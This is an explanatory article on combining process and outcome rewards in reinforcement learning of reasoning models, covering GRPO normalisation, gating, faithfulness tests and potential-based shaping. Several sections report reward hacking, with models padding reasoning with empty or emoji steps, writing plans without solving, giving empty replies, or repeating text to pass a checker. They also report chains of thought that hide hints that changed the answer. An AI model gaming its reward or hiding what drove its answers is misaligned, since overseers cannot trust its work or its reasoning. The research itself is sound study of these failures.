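# Adding process rewards to outcome rewards in language-model training, and whether this changes what models rely on

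## How a reward for reasoning is added to a reward for answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Usually the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, but some developers add a second reward for a property of the reasoning itself.

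For the question "What is 17 × 24?", the model samples, say, four complete responses, called rollouts. One begins with a reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought, that calculates 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. Another makes an addition error and ends at 398. A program compares each answer with 408 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The update then raises the probability of the rollouts that ended at 408 and lowers the probability of the rest. This process repeats over thousands of questions.

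An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Training with no other reward is outcome-only training, known in papers as RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). A process reward is based on the reasoning chain, such as a grade for each step or a measure of how much the answer depends on the chain. Any extra term added to the outcome reward is an auxiliary reward. Most auxiliary rewards are process rewards, but some are bonuses for brevity or correct formatting.

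### From scores to updates

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns scores into updates by comparing each rollout with the others for the same question. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. An older method, PPO, needs a second network of comparable size to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a trained reward model. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems,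 and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

Suppose one of four rollouts is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three are right, each right rollout gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Some researchers have dropped the division by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division gives more weight to questions whose rollouts nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, but removing it gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones, which may be the ones worth learning from.

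### What an outcome reward leaves open

Two models could write the same reasoning for 17 × 24 and both answer correctly nine times in ten, yet differ in whether they rely on that reasoning. In the first, the probability of 408 starts low and rises as the partial products appear, and changing the partial product 68 to 78 changes the answer to 418. In the second, 408 is already the most likely answer before the reasoning begins, and editing the reasoning does not change the answer. Both earn an average outcome reward of 0.9 per question. Because that reward depends only on the final answer, it does not directly train the second model to rely on its reasoning as the first does.

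A reward for answers can also affect reasoning indirectly. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) worked out that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO strengthens any feature that is more common among a question's correct rollouts than among its incorrect ones, and weakens any feature that is more common among the incorrect ones. They tested this on a small model that rewrites strings under a known grammar, where a program can check every step. The reward depended only on the output format and the final symbol, but GRPO still produced far fewer invalid steps than rejection fine-tuning, which imitates successful rollouts whole, including their bad steps.

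An outcome reward can reduce bad reasoning steps when those steps tend to produce wrong answers. But if chains that the model uses to reach its answer and chains it doesn't use succeed equally often, their average rewards are equal and GRPO favours neither. For example, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found puzzle tasks on which a model after outcome-only training gave the same answer however early they cut its chain. *HaPRL* (2026), which concerns agents that search for visual information, points out that an outcome reward likewise gives a lucky correct answer the same reward as one based on the evidence the agent found.

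### Why a small weight can have a large effect

The simplest remedy is a sum:

total reward = outcome reward + weight × auxiliary score

One would expect a small weight to give the auxiliary score a small influence. Under GRPO that is often false.

When every rollout in a group is correct, any positive weight on the auxiliary score gives the same GRPO advantages. Suppose four correct rollouts have auxiliary scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With a weight of 0.1, their total rewards are 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04, with a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.011. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With a weight of 10, the totals are 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, but the advantages are the same. The outcome reward is 1 for all four rollouts, so subtracting the mean removes it. The weight multiplies both the distance from the mean and the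 standard deviation, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other.

The example above calculates the standard deviation by dividing the summed squares by the number of rollouts, as *HaPRL* does. Dividing by one less than that number, another common convention, gives advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39. Most implementations also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. If the constant is one millionth, it has little effect in this example until the weight falls to about 0.00001, and even then the top rollout gets an advantage of 0.71.

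Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived this cancellation for a small model that they trained on 30 competition problems without reference answers, using agreement with the majority answer in place of correctness. A group in which every rollout agrees would normally produce no update. Adding an auxiliary score gives the group full-size advantages, even if the score changes the reward by only a few hundredths. They caution that the size of the parameter change depends on gradients and on the algorithm's limits on each update, as well as on the advantage.

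The effect should grow as training goes on, since a better model produces more groups in which every answer is right, and in those groups the auxiliary score alone determines what the model learns. Random scores for the four rollouts would yield advantages just as large as meaningful ones, so Gwak and Ritter ran a control with random scores. They also describe a stricter control that shuffles the real scores among the agreeing rollouts, which preserves the spread of rewards but breaks the link between score and text. An experimenter who compares a process reward only with outcome-only training cannot tell whether a gain came from the property that the reward measures or from updates that would otherwise have been zero.

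A bonus has no effect if every correct rollout in the group gets the same one. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case and shows that multiplying every correct rollout's reward by a common factor leaves the advantages unchanged. A process reward can therefore affect what a model learns within a group only if it differs between rollouts for the same question.

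### When a wrong answer beats a right one

When a group has both right and wrong answers, the weight no longer cancels. The table gives the advantages for a group of two right and two wrong rollouts. Its last column shows gating, an alternative in which only correct rollouts receive the auxiliary term.

| Rollout | Auxiliary score | Added, weight 0.1 | Added, weight 1 | Added, weight 3 | Gated, weight 3 |
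|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.67 |
| B, right | 0.4 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| C, wrong | 0.9 | −0.92 | 0.00 | 1.11 | −0.98 |
| D, wrong | 0.1 | −1.08 | −1.62 | −1.56 | −0.98 |

A rollout with a wrong answer earns more total reward than one with a right answer when its lead in auxiliary score, multiplied by the weight, exceeds 1, the reward for a correct answer. Rollout C's auxiliary score is 0.7 higher than A's and 0.5 higher than B's, so C earns more than A at weights above about 1.43 and more than B at weights above 2. At a weight of 3, training raises the probability of C, the well-written wrong answer, the most and lowers the probability of a correct one.

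Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when it scores below every correct one. At a weight of 1, C's reward equals the group mean. At 1.2, C still ranks below both correct rollouts, but its advantage is positive, so the update makes its wrong answer more likely.

If auxiliary scores run from 0 to 1, a weight below 1 guarantees that no wrong rollout outranks a right one. But when every rollout in a group is wrong, the outcome reward is 0 for all of them and the weight cancels as before, so the auxiliary scores alone determine the advantages. With scores of 0.1 to 0.4, the highest-scoring wrong rollout gets an advantage of 1.34. If the score tracks progress towards a solution, this provides a signal on hard questions where outcome-only training has none, but if it tracks polish, the model will learn to write polished errors.

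### Adding the term or gating it

Gating, which gives the auxiliary reward only to correct rollouts, removes both problems. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to programming tasks. A solution receives a reasoning score from a trained reward model, on top of the outcome reward, only if it passes all its tests. Fan, Zhang and colleagues gate the score because a neural network's score is easier to exploit than a test suite, so under a plain sum the model could raise its reasoning score without writing better programs. When every program in a group works, differences in the reasoning scores still provide a training signal. Format and outcome rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's benchmark average from 50.4% to 54.9%, and the gated reasoning reward raised it to 58.5%.

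Gates differ in strength. *HaPRL* multiplies the outcome reward by the process score, so a correct answer with a process score of 0 earns no more than a wrong answer. In Fan and colleagues' version, the same rollout would keep its full outcome reward. Gwak and Ritter combine a gate with a cap, so that a rollout that agrees with the majority earns at least 0.95 and one that disagrees earns −1. The cap ensures that agreeing rollouts always rank above disagreeing ones, but it does not limit the advantages in a unanimous group, for the reason already given.

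Evidence from outside reasoning chains also favours gating over choosing a weight carefully. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximises the easy one whatever the weights. Giving the easy reward only after the model had met the harder target worked better than giving the harder target a larger weight. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a plainer failure in agents that edit video. With a fixed weight on the process reward, that reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after the thirtieth update. In this setup, 44.1% of rollouts ran out of room before delivering a result, compared with 0.3% under outcome-only training. The remedy was to fade the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. This brought the average on three task types to 0.568, compared with 0.559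 for outcome-only training. On a further type, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training.

Gating also has drawbacks. While building their test set, Fan and colleagues noticed that a sound plan can fail because of a missing import and that a flawed one can pass by luck. A gate gives no process reward to the first but allows it for the second. It also provides almost no process reward on questions that the model almost never gets right. Like a plain sum, it still rewards a correct rollout that games the process score. Yu and colleagues added their auxiliary term to the reward for every rollout, right or wrong, and accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training, so a plain sum is not necessarily harmful.

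A third option is to change the normalisation. Liu and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward, then add the advantages using the rewards' weights. In an all-correct group, the outcome part is zero and the auxiliary part keeps its weight, so a small weight again produces a small update compared with the other questions in the batch. Not dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect: in the group of four correct rollouts with a weight of 0.1, the advantages would range only from −0.015 to 0.015. When Liu and colleagues removed this division on a task where a model learns to call software tools, correctness improved as much as with their own method, but the model failed to learn the required format.

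All these designs give the whole rollout a single total reward. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward at the end of each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. Step rewards can change which behaviour receives the most reward, and potential-based shaping is the classical way to prevent this.

### Four things called faithfulness

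Designers often justify a process reward by saying that it makes reasoning more faithful. The usual definition, which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take from earlier work, is that an explanation should accurately represent the reasoning behind the model's prediction. In practice researchers measure at least four different things under that name:

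- The answer depends on the chain: change the chain and the answer changes. This is reliance on the chain, and causal importance (CIR) is one score for it.
- The chain reports what influenced the answer, including influences that the model might be expected to leave out, such as a tip in the prompt.
- The chain agrees with the answer. If the working ends at 408, so does the final line. This is answer consistency.
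- A source backs the steps, such as a document that the user supplied. This is source support.

A chain of reasoning can easily have some of these four properties and lack others. Suppose a user attaches a contract, asks for its notice period, and remarks that it is probably 60 days. The contract gives 30. One model misreads the clause to fit the remark, concludes 60, and answers 60. Its answer may depend entirely on the chain and certainly agrees with it, but the chain omits the remark and misstates the contract. Another model quotes the clause correctly, concludes 30, and answers 30, but would have answered 30 whatever it had written. Its chain has source support and answer consistency, but the answer does not rely on it. A reward for any one of the four properties can therefore raise that property without changing the others.

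Sufficiency (SR) measures whether another model reads the same answer from the chain with and without the question. This shows how clear and complete the text is to a reader, but a text can be clear even if it played no part in producing the answer.

Checking answer consistency and source support requires comparing texts. Fan and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o judge whether each program implemented the plan in its reasoning, and two authors then checked the judgements by hand. To test reliance, an experimenter has to intervene.

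### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain

Lanham and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set out the standard interventions. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains of reasoning per question. The chains averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

In the early cut-off test, the experimenter deletes the end of the chain and asks the model to answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain after every sentence and recorded how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The chain's effect on accuracy did not reliably predict how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, a logic test, the chain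 added only one percentage point of accuracy, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is cut short, that is good evidence that it did not need the deleted part. It is weaker evidence that the model did not need the reasoning at all, because the first sentence may have been enough to produce the answer. If the answer changes, the deleted text mattered, but it may not accurately explain why the model gave its original answer. The change may also be partly due to the unusual input, since models rarely see reasoning that stops halfway.

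Inserting mistakes tests the chain's content more directly. A second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, the original model continues the chain from there, and the experimenter checks whether the answer changes. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the correct chain takes 24% of 30% and reaches 7.2%. When 20% replaces 24%, the model follows the altered chain and calculates 6%, finds no such option, and picks 4.67% instead of 7.2%. This test ranked tasks in nearly the same order as cutting the chain off early. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it later in the text. The method also depends on the quality of the errors, which were plausible at least 80% of the time.

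Filler text tests whether a reasoning chain helps only because it gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for the question, and accuracy did not rise on any task. For that model, extra length alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. The result does not rule out hidden computation alongside meaningful words, and it may not apply to models trained with filler. In a related test, another model reworded the chain and accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against the model storing information in its particular choice of words.

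### Planting a hint

None of those interventions shows whether the chain mentions everything that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding biasing features to the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct options among the worked examples, or an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains did not mention them.

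In later versions, the experimenter asks the model a question, records its answer, and asks again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. Only cases where the model switches to the hinted option count. A judge, usually another language model, then checks each chain of thought for any mention of the hint. The rate of hint acknowledgement is the share of these chains that mention it.

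Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training. By Young's account, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that outcome-based reinforcement learning brought only modest improvements, which soon levelled off.

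A chain that omits a hint that changed the answer leaves out something a reader would want to know, but Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the omission does not show that the chain played no part in the answer. On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. When they replaced each of those chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the model had been relying on chains that the test classed as unfaithful. In a further analysis, part of the hint's influence passed through chains that never mentioned it.

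They also sampled repeatedly. For one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single chains are often incomplete rather than unfaithful, as critics call them. That is a fair point about what the model can put into words, but it is of little help to a user who sees only one chain. For hints in metadata or visual markers, sampling more chains hardly raised the chance of a mention.

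The test covers only influences that the experimenter thought to plant, and a chain of thought can mention a hint without explaining its effect. The measured rate also depends on the classifier. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates spanning 12.9 percentage points, so a comparison of two training methods needs the same hints and the same classifier for both.

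## Rewarding correct steps in mathematics

School mathematics is a good setting for comparing rewards for answers with rewards for steps, because a program can check the answer and a person can check every step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They never added a process reward to an outcome reward in training.

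### Right answers from faulty working

The most outcome-based version began with a general language model and five worked examples in its prompt. The model sampled 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer regardless of their working, and repeated the cycle. The most process-based version learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K.

Other versions used a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. An outcome-trained reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end at the right answer, so it needed no labels beyond the answers. A process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. To train it, human annotators compared 1,560 of the language model's solutions with the reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, which gave 9,856 step labels. The language model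 then trained on the highest-scoring whole solutions under the outcome-trained reward model, or on the highest-scoring single next steps under the process reward model.

At test time, the language model again sampled 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. For each version in the table, annotators read 200 selected solutions with correct answers and looked for wrong steps.

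| Training | Picked by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then on right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| On right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
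| On the outcome-trained reward model's choices | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then on the outcome-trained reward model's choices | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then on the process reward model's choices | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When answers were chosen by majority vote, models trained on right answers and models trained to imitate people had nearly the same share of wrong answers. But 19.8% of the right answers had a faulty step after training on right answers, compared with 11.4% after imitation. In one example, the model correctly calculated that someone who uses 6 face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

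Much of the improvement further down the table came from selecting among samples. For the model that imitated people, the rate of faulty working fell from 11.4% to 4.4% when the outcome-trained reward model replaced the majority vote, with no change to the language model itself. Holding the selection method fixed isolates the effect of training. When the outcome-trained reward model selected the samples, the rate was 12.4% after training on right answers and 5.5% after training on that reward model's choices. These figures average over raters. If an error counts only when both raters marked it, the rates are 2.1% and 2.6%, so the apparent gain from training consists of errors that only one rater marked.

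The effect of training is easier to see in final-answer error when the model writes only one solution, so there is no picking. Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model got 41.1% of answers wrong after imitation. Further training on right answers reduced this to 35.0%, training on the process reward model's choices to 34.4%, and training on the outcome-trained reward model's choices to 31.2%. Uesato and colleagues measured errors in reasoning only on picked solutions, so the same comparison can't be made for reasoning.

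A reward model trained only on outcomes can reduce reasoning errors. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. In school mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to spot bad steps predicts outcomes fairly well. It can also score the sounder of two solutions higher when both reach the right answer, which checking the answer alone cannot do. The researchers warn that this may not hold in fields where bad steps often lead to highly rated outcomes.

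### Step scores inside the training loop

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, combined a process reward model with the outcome reward. Apart from a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, their reward was:

total reward = 5 × outcome reward + sum of the step scores

One method replaced human annotators with sampling. A 7-billion-parameter model continued each partial solution eight times, and the latest step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. This test is generous because a step can pass without contributing anything, as long as the answer is still within reach after it. A restatement of the problem or a repeat of the previous line should therefore pass easily.

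A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 24.9% of the MATH problems before training and 30.6% after training with the outcome reward alone. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", each of which scored above 0.9 although none did any mathematics. It then wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but there were so many steps that the total came to 146, while a right answer earned 5.

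Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get no reward and bad steps get a negative one. The second fix, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. When these differences are summed over a solution, every score cancels except the first step's, so extra steps no longer raise the total. Clipping alone brought accuracy to 30.3%, Delta alone to 30.7%, and both together to 31.4%, which was less than one percentage point above the outcome reward on this model. On five other models, the combination also beat the outcome reward on all but one measure.

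The reward models in this experiment were of a type that works well for picking among finished solutions, but that did not make them useful for training. Gwak and Ritter found a similar mismatch between selecting chains and training when they compared two signals. A judge preferred correct chains selected by the model's confidence over randomly chosen correct chains by a net 13.2 percentage points. A signal based on how the model's uncertainty varies along the chain did 7.7 points worse than random choice. But as training bonuses, the two signals raised average accuracy by almost the same amount, 2.03 and 2.08 points.

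DeepSeek dropped process reward models when it built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and its report lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek gave three reasons: general reasoning does not divide cleanly into steps; automatic labels for steps are unreliable, while human labels do not scale; and a model in training learns to exploit the reward model, which must then be retrained using substantial resources. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished responses.

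### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attributed much of the exploitation to adding up the scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of the rewards that follow it. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Suppose four steps score 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. The sum is 1.0, and ten more steps at 0.5 would raise it to 6.0. The minimum stays at −0.4 however many good steps the model adds. Every step up to and including the worst one gets a credit of −0.4, and the steps after it get zero.

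Training with summed step scores collapsed at update 25. By update 80, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Generous automatic labels cannot explain this, because the process reward model was trained on PRM800K, a set of step labels from human annotators. The reward model scored steps that planned the solution higher than steps that carried it out, and the language model learned to write plans without solving the problems.

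With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Across five benchmarks, the same model averaged 48.3% with outcome rewards alone, 49.3% with process rewards alone, and 53.3% with process rewards on every problem and outcome rewards on a tenth of them. Nearly all of the combination's gain over outcome rewards alone came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 46.0%. The combination also beat outcome rewards alone on two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, with little or none of the difference coming from AMC23. On MATH-500, runs with process rewards matched the outcome-only run in about 30% as many updates.

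Using the minimum stops a model from earning more by padding, but it also means that each additional step can lower the reward. With process rewards alone, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually gave the safest responses, which were empty or contained only an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The process reward model did not penalise these because it reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more will follow. At update 270 the process score rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used process rewards alone. A different baseline, the average that each reward is compared with, penalised responses with more steps, and the model put its whole solution into one very long step.

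Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented the empty responses, but they did not always keep training stable. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards on another model, training collapsed at update 365. A few long, repetitive responses had ended in answers that the checking program accepted, and the model learned to repeat itself within five updates. The process reward model had not been trained on such repetition and did not give it lower scores.

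### Replacing the learned scorer

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a later design, PRIME, that derives step rewards from answer labels and keeps updating the reward model on the language model's new rollouts. Using answer labels avoids the need for step labels, and updating the reward model makes a fixed weakness in it harder to exploit. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a PRIME model averaged 48.9%, close to their own outcome-only result of 48.3% from the same base model.

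Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, score the reasoning chain as a whole instead of dividing it into steps. The score is based on the model's confidence, the chain's coherence, and the chain's relevance to the question, the supplied material and the answer. When they used the score to pick among one 8-billion-parameter model's responses, 78.6% of the picks were correct, compared with 67.2% for random picks. Picking by confidence alone did slightly worse than random. They report a gain of 8.8 points on a mathematics benchmark from training the same model with their score.

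A learned scorer is unnecessary where rules determine what each step should be. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a model on such a task outside mathematics, judging whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its results. Guidelines prescribe a sequence of questions, such as whether the trial report describes randomisation and whether anyone could have predicted the assignments. A decision tree turns the answers into a risk rating. A program rewards the model for asking the right question at each step and answering it correctly, and adds an outcome reward for the final rating. Because the guidelines fix the questions, the model should gain little reward by padding its reasoning with extra steps.

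A 7-billion-parameter model reached 81.5% accuracy with the outcome reward alone and 87.9% with the step rewards added. Accuracy rose by 2.1 and 3.9 points on two other test sets. Rewarding the right questions without checking the answers gave 83.1% accuracy, so most of the gain depended on the content of the steps. The full step reward without the outcome reward gave only 40.2% accuracy.

Although the checks are called "rule-based", they rely partly on a language model. The program compares each step with a stored label, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model generated those labels, with some human verification. Still, fixed labels worked better here than live scoring. When a neural network scored the steps during training, accuracy was 78.2% with one scorer and 76.8% with another. Outcome-only training reached 81.5%, which contradicts Pronesti and colleagues' claim that such scorers substantially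 improve on it.

Pronesti and colleagues also measured how often the final rating matched the one implied by the model's own step answers, a form of answer consistency. The rate was 89.5% after training with step rewards, compared with 36.2% to 50.7% for larger models without this training. They give no figure for the outcome-only model, so the high rate may not be due to the step rewards. The numbers also conflict. If 87.9% of ratings are correct and 89.5% are consistent, at least 77.4% must be both, but the paper reports 75.0%.

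*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a related design in which a program extracts claims from a structured chain and checks them against known facts about the problem. The weight on each kind of claim changes during training according to how well the model already handles it.

### Closeness to a reference chain

Questions with free-form answers may have neither fixed rules nor step labels. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own reference. Given the question and the correct answer, the model writes several chains of reasoning. *P2S* keeps the chain after which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability.

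Each step of an ordinary rollout then earns a reward based on how much the chain so far raises the probability of some remaining part of the reference chain. The baseline is the probability of the same text after a masked version of the rollout, so common phrases earn nothing merely for being common. The last step earns a reward based on the probability of the correct answer, and later steps count for more than earlier ones.

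Zhong and colleagues use this reward only when every properly formatted rollout in a group has failed, and otherwise use the outcome reward alone. The process reward therefore provides a training signal only where outcome-only training has none, so it never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. It also does not distinguish sound from faulty reasoning among right answers, which was the problem in Uesato and colleagues' study.

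On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic and sorting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 68.4% across three judges without the process reward and 70.7% with it. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 74.4% to 77.3%. On medical questions, the smaller model improved from 22.4% to 24.3%. The quality of the reference mattered a great deal, since accuracy on DROP fell to 66.2% with a randomly chosen reference chain, below the result with no process reward.

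Zhong and colleagues call this a "path faithfulness reward", but it measures how closely a rollout resembles a reference. The model wrote that reference after seeing the answer, so it may be a justification constructed backwards from the answer. A rollout that resembles the reference may be more useful for reaching the answer, but the resemblance does not show how the model reached its own answer.

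### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping deals with exploitation by restricting the form of the added reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the method in 1999, long before reasoning models. It begins with a potential, written Φ, a number for every stage of a response. For a mathematics problem, Φ could be the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from the text so far. Each step then earns the change in potential:

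added reward = γ × Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training often sets it to 1, and the terms then cancel in pairs. For a response with three steps, the sum is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

Φ₀ depends only on the question, so it is the same for every response to that question. If Φ₃, the potential of the finished response, is also the same for every response, then shaping adds the same constant to every response's reward. This doesn't change which response earns the most, so the best policy (the best way of choosing what to write) stays the same.

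If each step's reward is the change in a potential that starts at 0.5 for the question and is 0 at the end of every response, the rewards for any response total −0.5. A response whose potential rises to 0.6 and then 0.9 before it ends receives 0.1, 0.3 and −0.9. One whose potential drops to 0.2 before it ends receives −0.3 and −0.2. Repeating a step while the potential stays at 0.9 adds nothing to the total, whereas a plain sum of step scores would increase by 0.9.

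Shaping can still help a model learn, because it changes the credit for individual steps. The shaping terms from a given step onwards add up to minus the potential before that step. If the answer turns out right, a step taken when success looked unlikely therefore gets more credit. This benefit requires separate credit for each step. If GRPO gives each rollout a single total, shaping only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the advantages.

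With a discount factor below 1, shaping requires the potential at the end of the response to be zero, because the discounted value of any other constant would depend on the response's length. In Gao and colleagues' Delta method, the step rewards also cancel when summed, except for the first step's score, which the model can still raise. The method keeps the total reward from growing without limit but doesn't give the guarantee that shaping does.

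### Does a bonus on the finished response keep the guarantee?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim this guarantee for a bonus that depends on the whole chain. They trained a reward model on pairs of chains with right answers, so that it would judge the quality of reasoning separately from correctness. Their gated reward is

total reward = outcome reward × (0.8 + 0.2 × quality)

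where quality lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1. They state that this reward has the same set of best policies as the outcome reward alone.

They treat quality as a potential that is zero at the question, so the shaping terms add up to the quality of the finished response, which is the bonus they give. But shaping preserves the best policies only if this bonus is the same for every response, in which case it could not favour one correct chain over another. The proof has a gap at its last step, where it subtracts the potential from the value of every stage. Once the response has ended, no reward remains, so the value must be zero and the subtraction works only if the final potential is zero too.

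A small example shows that the claim is false. Suppose a question has two correct responses, with quality 0.2 and 0.9. Under the outcome reward, both earn 1, so a model that always writes either one gets the highest possible reward. Under the gated reward, they earn 0.84 and 0.98, so only a model that always writes the second gets the highest possible reward.

The gated reward does give a weaker guarantee. If the model can learn to answer every question correctly, any policy that is best under this reward gives only right answers, because every right answer earns more than every wrong one. But a real model may have to trade accuracy against quality. A model that is right 90% of the time with quality 0.1 earns 0.738 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with quality 0.9 earns 0.784, so training would favour the less accurate model.

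This did not happen in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% accuracy on mathematics benchmarks with the outcome reward and 46.0% with the quality bonus. On science and general reasoning, it averaged 27.9% and 31.1%, respectively. Using another process reward model in the same formula gave 44.5% on mathematics and 30.1% on science and general reasoning, so some of the improvement seems to depend on what the score measures, not just on giving correct rollouts different rewards.

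The bonus also improved the reasoning according to an automated judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. This is weaker evidence, because Zhang and colleagues had trained their reward model on the same judge's preferences.

### Correct steps and reliance

A process reward model gives correct working for 17 × 24 full marks whether or not the language model relied on it. Uesato and colleagues likewise caution that the written reasoning in their own results need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

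None of the scores in these studies measures whether changing a step changes the answer. Pronesti and colleagues' task would make this simple to test. An experimenter could change the answer to one step, for instance from saying that the sequence of assignments was unpredictable to saying that it was predictable, and see whether the risk rating follows the decision tree. Comparing models trained with and without step rewards would show whether those rewards had increased reliance on the steps. The problems would need to be equally difficult in both cases, since a model may depend on its working simply because it cannot solve the problem without it.

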